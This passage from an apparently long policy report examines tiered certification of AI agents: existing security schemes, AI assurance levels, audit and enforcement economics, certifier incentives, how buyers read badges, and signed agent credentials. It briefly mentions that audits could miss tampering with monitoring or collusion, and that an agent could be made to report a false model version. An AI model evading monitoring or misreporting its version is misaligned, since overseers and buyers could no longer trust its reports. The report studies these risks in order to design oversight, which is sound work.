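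For the refund agent, a lower tier might cap each refund at $100 and rely on a yearly review of documents. An upper tier might permit refunds of up to $5,000 but add tests of every update, quarterly attacks by outside testers and unannounced audits. It could also cost more and qualify the operator for a higher insurance limit. Limiting what an agent may do protects customers even when the auditor has misjudged the operator, because an agent that can pay out only $100 at a time does less damage.

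### Schemes that already have levels

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels, and the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles determines which one it needs. GovWhitePapers counts 15 security controls at Level 1 and 110 at Level 2. Singapore's government labels smart home devices, such as routers and cameras, at four levels. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven levels.

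| Scheme | Level | What the level demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | 1 | 15 basic controls | The contractor itself |
| CMMC | 2 | 110 controls | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years |
| CMMC | 3 | Further controls against advanced attackers | Government assessors |
| Singapore's label | 1 | Basics such as unique default passwords and software updates | The manufacturer, by declaration |
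| Singapore's label | 2 | Secure design and development | The manufacturer, by declaration |
| Singapore's label | 3 | Analysis of the device's software | An approved laboratory |
| Singapore's label | 4 | Penetration testing | An approved laboratory |
| Common Criteria | 1 | Tests of the product's security functions | A licensed laboratory |
| Common Criteria | 4 | Tests and a methodical review of the design | A licensed laboratory |
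| Common Criteria | 7 | A mathematically verified design | A licensed laboratory |

A higher CMMC level requires more controls and, usually, a more independent assessor, whereas a higher Common Criteria level means only that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly. The Common Criteria level is separate from the manufacturer's list of security claims, so a firewall evaluated at level 4 against a short list may protect less than one evaluated at level 2 against a long list. A certifier of agents would have to make clear whether its tiers measure the controls required or the thoroughness of the evaluation.

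The defence department expected about 35% of its contractors to need an outside assessment at Level 2 of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification scheme, and only 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement on 10 November 2026, but in July the department suspended them and gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the rule would drive many companies out of defence work, and puts the cost to small businesses at over $7 billion.

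Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 remain in force (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*), though MORSECORP's inflated score shows that a self-assessed level can be unreliable. Some contractors still want the outside certificate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a firm that carries out CMMC assessments, were continuing towards Level 2 certification or already had it. Contractors who answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most, and they may expect the requirement to return.

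*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels for auditing the companies that develop frontier models. For each level, it lists the kinds of misconduct an audit could miss.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months of outside testing, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
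| AAL-2 | Months of work, partial access to the systems' internals, staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years of full access and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

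The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Even AAL-1 would cost several times what the operator earns from the certificate in the main example.

The underlying idea would still suit cheaper schemes, because each level is designed for a different degree of dishonesty. An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word, whereas an AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. An audit's detection rate therefore depends on the operator being audited. A light audit might find half of all honest mistakes but almost none of the lapses that an operator is trying to hide.

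### When careful and careless operators choose different tiers

An operator compares the extra benefit of the upper tier with the cost of meeting its requirements. In an invented example, the upper tier adds $40,000 a year in benefit. Meeting its requirements costs a careful operator $25,000 a year, because it already tests most of its updates, and a careless one $60,000. The careful operator gains $15,000 a year by moving up, while the careless one would lose $20,000 if it moved up and complied, so it stays in the lower tier if it is honest.

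It could also move up and cheat. If revocation costs it 200 and the certifier catches it with probability $q$ in a given year, cheating is worth $40-200q$. This is negative once $q$ exceeds 20%. With $\Delta B$ for the extra benefit, $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the careful and careless operators' costs, and $L$ for the loss from revocation, the two operators sort themselves honestly if

$$c_1 < \Delta B < c_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta B < qL$$

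The careful operator prefers to comply whenever $q$ exceeds 12.5%, even though cheating would save it 25. An audit rate that deters the careless operator therefore also deters the careful one.

The table shows what happens with different benefits if the certifier catches 25% of cheats each year.

| Extra benefit | Careful operator | Careless operator | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Would lose 5 by complying, so it stays down | Would lose 30 by cheating, so it stays down | Empty |
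| 40 | Gains 15 by complying | Would lose 10 by cheating, so it stays down | Careful operators only |
| 80 | Gains 55 by complying | Gains 20 by complying or 30 by cheating, so it cheats | A mixture |

A benefit of 20 is too small to cover the careful operator's costs. If the certifier caught fewer than 10% of cheats at that benefit, both operators would move up and cheat, and nobody in the upper tier would meet its standard. A benefit of 80 is large enough that the careless operator accepts the risk of revocation.

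If the certifier caught 35% of cheats, the careless operator would comply instead. Both operators would then hold the upper certificate, and buyers could no longer tell them apart. The tiers would fail to sort the operators, but the scheme could still succeed, because every certified agent would meet the stricter standard.

The loss of 200 would probably grow with the benefit, since part of what an operator loses through revocation is the upper tier's future income. If the loss were always five times the extra benefit, cheating would stop paying at a 20% chance of discovery, whatever the benefit. With a benefit of 80 and a 25% chance of discovery, the careless operator would then comply.

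Demoting cheats instead of revoking their certificates does not, by itself, deter operators who belong in the lower tier. A careless operator collects the extra 40 until an auditor catches it, then returns to the tier it would have been in anyway. More audits would shorten the cheating but not make it unprofitable. The certifier would have to add a fine, a forfeited deposit, or a period without any certificate. With a 25% chance of discovery, a fine of just over 160 would be enough.

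The certifier can widen the range of benefits that leads operators to sort themselves honestly by choosing requirements that cost careless operators much more than careful ones. Paperwork does this poorly because it costs both about the same. Adding 20 in paperwork costs would raise the careful operator's cost to 45, and that operator would no longer move up a tier.

Size causes a similar problem. Audits are a bigger burden for small firms, so a small, careful operator might gain only 10 from the upper tier and stay in the lower one. Buyers could then mistake it for a careless operator. The fear that small contractors would leave defence work suggests that CMMC was heading towards sorting firms by size as well as by care. Lower fees for small operators would help, provided the tests stayed the same.

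### Auditing past violators more often

Certifiers can also sort operators by their record. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, observed that American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. He showed that a regulator can get more compliance out of limited penalties by dividing firms into two groups and inspecting one of them more often. A firm that fails an inspection in the lenient group moves to the strict group and has to pass an inspection there to return.

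Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this scheme in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In one treatment, complying costs a firm 200 per period. The lenient group has a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group has a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient one 90% of the time. Firms give the next period's costs a weight of 0.9.

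The expected fine in the strict group is only 150, less than the cost of complying, so a firm that looked no further than the current period would violate. A forward-looking firm also wants to escape. Writing $p$ for the chance of inspection and $F$ for the fine, with 1 for the lenient group and 2 for the strict one, $u$ for the chance of release after passing, and $\beta$ for the weight on the next period, it complies in the strict group if its cost $c$ satisfies

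$$c \le p_2F_2 + \frac{\beta\,p_2\,u\,(p_2F_2-p_1F_1)}{1-\beta(1-p_1)}$$

The fraction is the value of the better chance of release. Here it is 202.5, which brings the total to 352.5. That exceeds the compliance cost of 200, so the firm complies. In the lenient group, the expected fine is only 10, so it violates. Over time, the firm spends 31% of its periods in the strict group, and inspectors visit in 29% of all periods. If they spread the same visits evenly, even a fine of 300 would produce an expected penalty of only 88, and the firm would never comply.

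The 114 students in the experiment responded to these incentives, but less sharply than the theory predicts. They complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one, rather than the predicted 100% and zero. When Cason and Gangadharan cut the chance of release from 90% to 10%, compliance in the strict group fell to 19%, so the prospect of release seems to account for much of the compliance there. Since many people didn't choose the most profitable option, a certifier should set penalties well above the calculated minimum.

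Evidence from real regulation also favours treating repeat offenders more harshly. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of American air pollution enforcement. When they simulated removing the escalation while keeping fines at the same level, pollution damage rose by 164%, though regulators have not tested this in practice. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information* that Harrington's result may fail when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs, as would be the case for a certifier of AI agents.

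A more basic drawback of the scheme for certification is that firms like the one in the experiment comply only while they are in the strict group. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, points out that two groups offer no advantage when the goal is full compliance. Even firms in the lenient group must then face an expected penalty above their compliance cost, as they would without groups. With a fine of 300, that would mean inspecting them in two periods out of three.

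Friesen's own scheme moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the lenient one. In the example, this would produce the same 31% compliance but require inspections in only about 9% of periods. The scheme would be unacceptable for a certificate, because most holders would be breaking the rules without being audited.

A certifier could still use Harrington's idea on top of a basic audit rate high enough to keep most operators compliant. The strict group would then be for the few operators whose compliance costs are unusually high. The certifier should not publish the groups as tiers, because buyers would be attracted to a label such as "trusted operator, fewer audits", and in the experiment the lightly inspected group broke the rules most.

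Operators can also leave a voluntary scheme, which a polluting factory can't do. At $50,000 per audit, the operator in the main example would quit if it had to pay for two a year. The certifier might therefore have to pay for part of the extra auditing, or keep operators in the strict group only briefly.

### Letting test scores decide what an agent may do

Instead of offering a menu of tiers, a scheme could assign them from test results. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes this for agents that spend money or sign contracts. Three tests measure whether an agent obeys constraints when its instructions are heavily shortened, whether it rejects made-up facts, and whether it changes its position in an ethical dilemma when it should. Each score earns a tier, and the agent receives the lowest of the three:

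$$\text{tier} = \min\,(g_1,\,g_2,\,g_3)$$

An agent's lowest score sets its tier, so one that obeys every constraint but believes any forged document can't make up for that weakness with its other scores. With tier thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an agent scoring 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65 would be in tier 3. The lowest of Baxi's five permission levels covers small pre-approved tasks. Higher levels allow an agent to negotiate contracts by itself, create and direct other agents, and finally modify itself. Each level has a spending limit.

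A score decays with age and is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda t}$ after time $t$. If $\lambda$ is 5% a month, the agent's 0.65 falls to 0.48 after six months, and the agent drops to tier 2 unless it passes a new test. Baxi describes this decay as slow at first and faster later, but exponential decay slows over time. Agents also face random audits, which become more likely as time passes since the last audit and are more frequent in higher tiers. Any change to the model's weights or architecture cancels the certification. A task that passes through several agents gets the lowest tier among them, so an uncertified agent can't use the permissions of a highly certified one.

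Baxi offers proofs of three results and no simulation, which the paper leaves to future work.

The first result is that an agent's possible losses stay below the limit for its tier. This follows almost directly from the scheme's rules, which impose that limit. It depends on somebody enforcing the limit and on the tests measuring the right things.

According to the second, an agent earns more by improving its weakest score than by becoming more capable. But the profit formula leaves out the cost of the improvement and assumes that a more capable agent earns nothing extra within its tier. An improvement also earns nothing until it carries the agent over a threshold, so an operator whose agent is far below the next threshold may have no reason to start.

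The third claim, that average safety never falls as the system grows, is wrong as stated. Baxi measures safety by averaging each agent's weakest score, weighted by how much that agent could lose. If the only agent has a score of 0.9 and 100 at stake, and another joins with a score of 0.6 and 50 at stake, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.8, although the newcomer passed its test and kept within its limit. The proof shows that the newcomer adds a positive amount to the total, which isn't enough to keep the average from falling.

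The evidence for testing robustness separately from capability is also weaker than it looks. Baxi reports almost no correlation (0.08) between a model's size and its resistance to made-up facts, but the study covered only nine models, so the true correlation could be anything from fairly strong and negative to strong and positive. The rule about the weakest score doesn't depend on this finding. It seems the most useful part of the proposal, and a certifier could adopt it without the rest.

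Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make access itself the reward for certification. They consider agents that act inside a user's account on someone else's platform, for example to compare products and place orders. Under their scheme, a platform may turn away an uncertified agent but can't refuse a certified one merely because it is automated. An agent qualifies if its risk is at or below a published limit $\bar K$. Its risk falls as the provider invests more, so the limit translates into a minimum investment:

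$$i^c=\frac{\rho_0/\bar K-1}{\rho_1}$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the risk with no investment and $\rho_1$ measures how effectively investment reduces it. With Zhang and Xu's illustrative values of $\rho_0 = 0.15$ and $\rho_1 = 2$, a risk limit of 0.03 requires an investment of 2.

If meeting the limit requires more investment than a provider would otherwise have made, and certification is still worth the cost, the provider invests just enough to pass, because extra safety brings no extra access. Providers would therefore cluster at the bottom of each tier, and a buyer should expect only the tier's minimum. Additional tiers would give good operators a reason to invest more.

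Zhang and Xu also show that only providers with low enough compliance costs certify, as long as the net gain from certification rises steadily as those costs fall. If the limit is too lenient, too much risk remains, but if it is too strict, most agents stay uncertified and platforms are free to exclude them. In their simulation, 19.5% of economic value is lost when platforms decide who gets in, 17.5% when users decide, and 9.5% with certification. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the ranking may not hold for any real platform.

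Measurement error makes a tier more expensive to reach. In Zhang and Xu's model, a certifier that wants to be confident in a noisy test result has to demand a margin below the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the certifier wants 95% confidence that the measured risk will meet the limit of 0.03, the agent's true risk has to be below about 0.014, which raises the necessary investment from 2 to 5. More accurate tests could therefore bring more careful operators into the upper tier without a change to its standard.

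### Whether a profit-seeking certifier would choose informative tiers

A company that sells certificates may earn more from vague tiers than from the informative ones assumed so far. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether a seller meets a minimum standard.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) illustrates the logic with an extreme case. If agents are worth anywhere from 0 to 100 and buyers assume that an uncertified one is worthless, the certifier can sell every operator the same certificate for 50 without testing anything. Certified agents then sell for their average value of 50, all of which goes to the certifier. Operators pay only because buyers would otherwise assume their agents are worthless. Certifiers of AI agents can't do this yet, because most agents are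 uncertified and buyers don't treat them as worthless.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. TRUSTe's lax privacy seal outlasted a stricter rival, so competition doesn't guarantee this.

According to Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024), a monopolist certifier can also make its test too precise. In their model, the seller learns its product's quality only when the certifier tests it, and can hide a bad result. The seller also gives up more when it sells a better product.

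In an example with invented numbers, agents are again worth between 0 and 100, with each value equally likely, and supplying an agent costs the operator 80% of its value. If the certifier sells exact scores, its most profitable fee is 18. At that fee, 56% of operators buy a test, and those whose agents score below 40 hide the result. Only a third of all agents get a published score, and the rest sell for 40.

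A regulator could instead make the certifier give every agent worth less than 80 the same basic grade and publish exact scores only above that. The most profitable fee then drops to 10, and every operator buys a test. The certifier wouldn't choose this design on its own, because it collects an average of 10 per operator under either design but pays for almost twice as many tests under this one. Buyers still learn more, with prices reflecting 49% of the variation in the agents' value, compared with 36% under exact scores.

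Asseyer and Weksler see the same pattern in real markets. Credit ratings have around 20 grades, and only about half of American municipal bonds have one. The Energy Star label for efficient appliances has two grades above failure and covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, reach a similar conclusion for a certifier that wants to inform the public and whose sellers already know their quality. Such a certifier should lump the lowest grades together, so that mediocre sellers apply, and report the top grades exactly.

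Tiers for AI agents might consist of one basic certificate that most operators can get, with finer grades above it. But the basic grade would have to include quite poor agents, which is harder to accept when they can harm people other than the buyer. Limiting what agents with only the basic certificate may do would reduce that risk.

Celik and Strausz find another way a monopolist's tiers can mislead. Operators in their model know something about their own quality, and tests can reveal more. The certifier's most profitable menu completely separates operators by what they already know but withholds test information. In one version, the certifier runs no tests and sells badges at different prices, so buyers infer quality from what the operator paid. Every operator makes zero profit whichever badge it buys, so it gains nothing by choosing the honest one. A certifier that sold a "gold" badge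 without extra testing would be relying on very fragile incentives.

These models mostly treat quality as fixed, but an operator can become more careful. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) allows for this and finds that a profit-seeking certifier raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers had full information.

Fee rules can also affect the tiers. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) compares flat fees with fees that depend on the result. A certifier that can charge more for a better grade can maximise its profit while disclosing everything. With a flat fee, weak sellers wouldn't pay for a certificate that exposed them, so the certifier gives some weak and strong sellers the same grade.

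The ban on result-based fees in California's SB 813 removes a reason to inflate grades (one the model does not include), but it could also encourage vaguer grades. The state agency that approves certifiers could counter this by specifying which test results they have to publish.

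## Whether buyers can tell certified from uncertified providers

Tiers and grades raise an operator's income only if buyers respond to them. In the main example, the certificate is worth $100,000 a year if all buyers reward it. With permanent revocation and annual audits that find half of all lapses, it has to bring in $46,700 a year to keep the operator compliant. If the certificate's value is proportional to the share of buyers who reward it, at least 47% of them would have to do so.

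A buyer who wants to reward the right operators has to establish that the certificate is real, is still valid, covers the agent on offer, and gives useful information about how the agent behaves.

### Checking a vendor's badge

A vendor might earn an AIUC-1 certificate in March for a refund agent, then in October offer a shop a second agent that also handles exchanges and runs on a newer model, using sales slides that carry the AIUC-1 badge. According to Fin, certified companies may use the badge in sales material and website footers, so the vendor may be allowed to show it even though it earned the certificate for the first agent.

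Anyone can copy a certification badge, so a buyer should look the vendor up in a public register. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies add AIUC-1 certification to their entries in its STAR Registry. Only companies already in the registry can do this, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a badge is fake. An entry alone also doesn't prove that anyone audited the company, because the registry's first level for AI involves no outside audit (Cloud Security Alliance, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*).

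A certifier could also issue a signed credential, a file listing the holder, the agent and the dates. The certifier signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it. But a vendor can present a genuine file alongside an agent it doesn't cover.

Buyers may not be able to tell from a registry whether a certificate is current. An expiry date shows when a certificate lapses, and a certifier's revocation list shows whether it has been revoked, but these help only buyers who check them. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Alpharun*, the registry entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching shows the AIUC-1 mark and a general description of the standard, but no expiry date. The entry also shows "Listed Since: 2025-07-21", which a hurried buyer could mistake for the certificate's date, although the registry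 didn't accept AIUC-1 until eleven months later. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, each outside certificate is maintained by its issuer, so a careful buyer would ask AIUC whether it had suspended the certificate.

The vendor's certificate passes the first two checks but doesn't cover this agent. The shop can find this out only from a scope statement that names the product, model version, tools and data flows. Zeltser warns that when the scope is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

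Public announcements rarely make clear exactly what was certified. UiPath names the three products that testers examined, but not the model versions. Intercom announced that the company was certified, but the text ties the certification to one agent, Fin. ElevenLabs had its own agents tested, but it advertises insurance for the agents its customers deploy. Those customers choose their own instructions and tools, so a buyer would want to know how much of the testing applies to a customer's version.

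Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that companies with several agents typically start certification with the riskiest. Sigman works for Schellman, which has seen companies make this choice firsthand but also sells the audits.

It is less clear what a certificate covers once the vendor puts a newer model into the certified agent. Under AIUC-1, the vendor's own staff can approve this change, and the next outside test could be three months away. If the vendor switched models every four months, the model tested for the original certificate would be in use for only a third of the certificate's life.

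To judge whether a certificate means anything, a shop needs the full report, which contains the test results, the controls the auditor reviewed and the version of the standard. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report and not just the badge. The report is long and technical, though, and a small shop may have nobody who can judge whether the tests resemble its own use. Even an expert can't learn much from a report that the auditor copied from another client's.

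### What happened when browsers hid a certificate

Web browsers provide unusually good evidence on whether people notice certificates. An extended validation (EV) certificate confirms which legal entity controls a website. A company had to go through days or weeks of checks to get one, and browsers used to display the certified company's name beside the web address. A fake bank site wasn't supposed to be able to get a certificate in the bank's name, so in theory customers could spot it by the missing name.

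Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this on Google Chrome users. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users and kept it for a control group of the same size. Each group included millions of browsers. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have entered less information or left sooner.

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
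|---|---|---|
| Form submissions per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Offers to fill in a saved card that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits on which users opened the site information box | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The margin of error for forms is about a third of a percentage point, so hiding the name had almost no effect on whether people submitted them. People clicked on the name more often when it was there, but mostly did nothing afterwards, so many of the clicks may have been accidents. After Thompson and colleagues corrected for running many tests, one of the twenty most popular sites with EV certificates showed a statistically significant drop in visits.

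The experiment simulated a copy of a site that was perfect except for the missing certificate. With a cruder fake, a missing name might have prompted some people to look at the address, but Thompson and colleagues didn't test that.

In a survey, 1,242 people in the US and UK saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company's name. This mimics a real attack, in which someone registers a company of the same name abroad and gets a genuine certificate for it. At most 8% of any group mentioned the wrong code, including one participant who wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

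Browsers then stopped displaying the company name prominently. Safari had already dropped it in 2018. Chrome moved it behind the padlock icon in September 2019 and Firefox planned to follow in October, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, explained that the display took up valuable space, could show confusing company names and didn't lead people to make safer choices.

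In *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator*, Sectigo objected that EV certificates were on 7% of harmless sites and only 0.4% of phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords). Sectigo sells these certificates, but the figures come from university research. People ignored the certificate even though, if the figures are right, it was about seventeen times as common on harmless sites as on phishing sites, which made it far more informative than TRUSTe's privacy seal.

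Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people when something is wrong, such as a full page that blocks the site. A marketplace for AI agents could do the same by stopping a purchase when the certificate doesn't match the agent, instead of adding another badge to the page.

### What people do with security labels

People pay more attention to a label when they are shown it while choosing a product. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between imaginary smart TVs, cameras, thermostats and wearables that differed in price, functions and whether they had a security label. Each participant saw one of seven labels, including grades A, D and G, a simple seal, and lists of security features. People were more likely to choose a labelled device unless the label implied weak security. For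 two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for premium functions.

Participants in that experiment did not have to buy anything, and people tend to overstate what they would pay when no purchase is required. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers* (Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini, 2024) describes a study designed so that participants did best by revealing what they would really pay. These participants too paid a significant premium for devices whose labels showed good security and privacy.

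But participants preferred a device with no label to one whose label admitted bad practices, because they didn't assume that a missing label meant the worst practices. A careless manufacturer therefore does better to leave the label off, which is why Cranor and colleagues recommend making labels compulsory. The buyers in Celik and Strausz's example, by contrast, treat every uncertified agent as worthless. If buyers of AI agents behave like the participants, a lower tier with an unflattering name could be worth less to operators than no certificate, and they would avoid it.

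The amount of detail on a label matters too. In *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed 518 buyers of smart devices three versions of a label. People preferred the two fuller versions and mostly understood them. Few scanned the QR code for further details, and explaining its purpose beforehand helped only a little. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, by Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the 500 participants also favoured labels dense with information at first, but moved towards simpler designs after using the labels to compare products. A sensible label for an AI agent might therefore print the agent's name, model version, tier and expiry date, and leave the rest to the report.

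Businesses should do better than shoppers, since many employ people to assess suppliers. Sigman writes that large companies increasingly ask about AI governance when they evaluate vendors, but gives no figures. Stan describes Lovable's certificate as aimed at procurement teams. But a procurement officer who requires a certificate without reading the report behind it rewards a vendor whose certificate doesn't cover the agent being bought as much as one whose certificate does. Surveys of business buyers would be more informative if they measured how many check a certificate's scope, as well as how many require a certificate.

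### When too few buyers understand certificates

In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model a market in which certificates are always truthful but only some buyers understand them. A credence good is one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair. Two operators each decide whether to sell a basic agent or a reliable one. The reliable agent makes fewer mistakes but is slower and costs more to build and run. All buyers notice price and speed, but only those who understand the certificate take reliability into account.

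Suppose a market has 1,000 buyers, and a reliable agent would prevent mistakes that cost each of them $40,000 a year. The agent is slower, which costs each buyer $4,000. The operator pays an extra $6,000 per customer to run it and $4 million a year to develop it. Buyers also differ in which operator suits their existing software, and the better fit is worth up to $30,000 to a buyer.

If both operators sell the basic agent, each charges $30,000, serves half the market and earns $15 million. If 40% of buyers understand certificates and one operator switches to the reliable agent, it can charge $38,000 and win 53% of buyers, while its rival cuts its price to $28,000. The operator that switches earns $17.1 million after running costs, $2.1 million more than before, but developing the reliable agent costs $4 million. So neither operator switches, although a single reliable operator would make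 buyers and operators together about $12 million a year better off.

Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If an operator can't change how many buyers understand its certificate, their condition for switching becomes

$$\frac{g}{3}+\frac{g^2}{18t} > F, \qquad g=\lambda v-\ell-c$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of buyers who understand the certificate, $v$ the value of reliability, $\ell$ the cost of slowness, $c$ the extra running cost, $t$ the value of a better fit and $F$ the cost of development. In the example, the share has to exceed 53% before one operator switches, and about 57% before both do. The full model also lets an operator raise the share by spending more on certification, which makes the trap smaller but doesn't always remove it.

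The threshold depends on how operators set prices. In the model, each operator sells one agent at one price, but business software prices are often negotiated. If both operators could negotiate separately with the buyers who understand certificates, and the reliable operator kept its basic agent for everyone else, the reliable operator would earn an extra $4.7 million in the example. That would make development profitable and lower the threshold to 34%. The trap therefore seems more likely for agents sold to small firms from a price list than for agents sold to banks.

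The model also helps explain why three common remedies aren't interchangeable. A standardised certificate raises the share of buyers who can compare operators, but has no effect on buyers who never look. In the example, it would solve the problem if it raised that share from 40% to above 53%.

A minimum standard works regardless of what buyers understand, because it bans the basic agent. In the example, the ban would leave the market $22 million a year better off, a larger gain than a single reliable operator would bring. But if the agent only quoted opening hours, reliability would save each buyer $12,000 instead of $40,000. The ban would then cost the market $6 million, because both operators would have to pay for development that buyers hardly need.

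Liability makes the basic agent more expensive for its operator. When 40% of buyers understand certificates, one operator would switch from the basic agent if using it meant paying about $5,300 more in damages per customer each year. If no buyers understood them, the extra damages would have to be about $21,300, roughly half the harm from the basic agent's extra mistakes. Both figures assume that customers can trace a mistake to the operator and that the operator has the money to pay.

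Zhang and colleagues suggest combining certification with liability by reducing liability for certified operators, as early drafts of California's SB 813 would have done. They assume that certificates are always truthful and that quality never changes, so the combination looks safer in their model than it would if operators could lapse after an audit.

### When software does the checking

Software can check certificates consistently, however many there are. Some buyers of AI agents' services will themselves be agents, and platforms can check every agent that connects to them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish three things a system for automated checks needs. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. Certification provides assurance about the agent's behaviour and properties. An agent ID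 holds this information for a particular running copy of the agent, since two copies can have different tools and users.

In a simple version of the check, the buyer's software sends the agent a random number, and the agent signs it with a secret key that only it should hold. This shows that the agent hasn't copied somebody else's credential. The software then verifies the certifier's signature and checks that the credential hasn't expired, isn't on the revocation list, and covers the tools the buyer wants to use. If the list is unavailable, the software must either refuse the agent or accept a credential that may have been revoked. Web browsers have often accepted certificates in this situation, which lets an attacker who can block the list keep using a revoked one.

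Some tools for identifying approved agents already exist. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes an "AI Agent Passport", a signed record of an agent's identity, policies, capabilities and human owner. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, shopping agents sign their requests so that shops can confirm Visa approved the agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay also requires agents to register. These payment checks mainly protect shops from unknown agents and help prevent fraud, but they don't establish whether an agent invents refund policies.

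| System | Identity | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web certificate | Who controls the web address | Nothing |
| EV certificate | The legal entity behind the site | Nothing |
| DigiCert's passport | The agent and its owner | The policies set for it, without proof that it follows them |
| Payment networks' checks | The agent, and its approval by the network | Little beyond payments |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company | Controls, by the company's own account |
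| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | Whether it manages AI by the required procedures |
| AIUC-1 | The company and the product in scope | Controls and test results |

Proof of identity still helps enforce certificates, because an operator that loses its certificate can't easily return under a new name if every agent it runs has to identify the same legal owner. Chan and colleagues note that the owner's name needn't be public, as long as an authorised party can obtain it after an accident.

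AI agents that shop for people can also be careless about badges. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the position, price and badges of products in a simulated shop to see what AI shopping agents would choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that the agents responded differently to sponsored labels than to the platform's endorsements. An agent that picks a product because the page displays a badge is no safer than a person who does so. It has to verify the badge's signature, which requires machine-readable records. Cranor and colleagues propose a central, machine-readable register for smart devices, which would also let shops and consumer groups build comparison tools.

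Platforms could have a large effect on the quality trap. Suppose a quarter of the buyers in the example used platforms that admitted only reliable, certified agents, and 40% of the remaining buyers understood certificates. The share of buyers whose choices reflected reliability would rise to 55%, just enough for one operator to switch. The platforms would need to check conduct as well as identity, because a careless operator can prove who it is as easily as a careful one.

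Automatic checks would also catch the vendor with the newer model if its credential listed the model version and the agent reported its version correctly. A dishonest operator could have the agent report the old version, so preventing this would require evidence from someone else, such as the company that supplies the model. If the versions had to match exactly, even honest operators would lose a valid credential with every small update until the certifier signed a new one. AIUC-1's examples of changes that need formal approval could be a starting point for deciding which updates need a new signature.

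## Whether auditors paid by the operator report what they find

Software can confirm that a certificate is genuine, but not that the auditor reported everything it found. The operator usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client.

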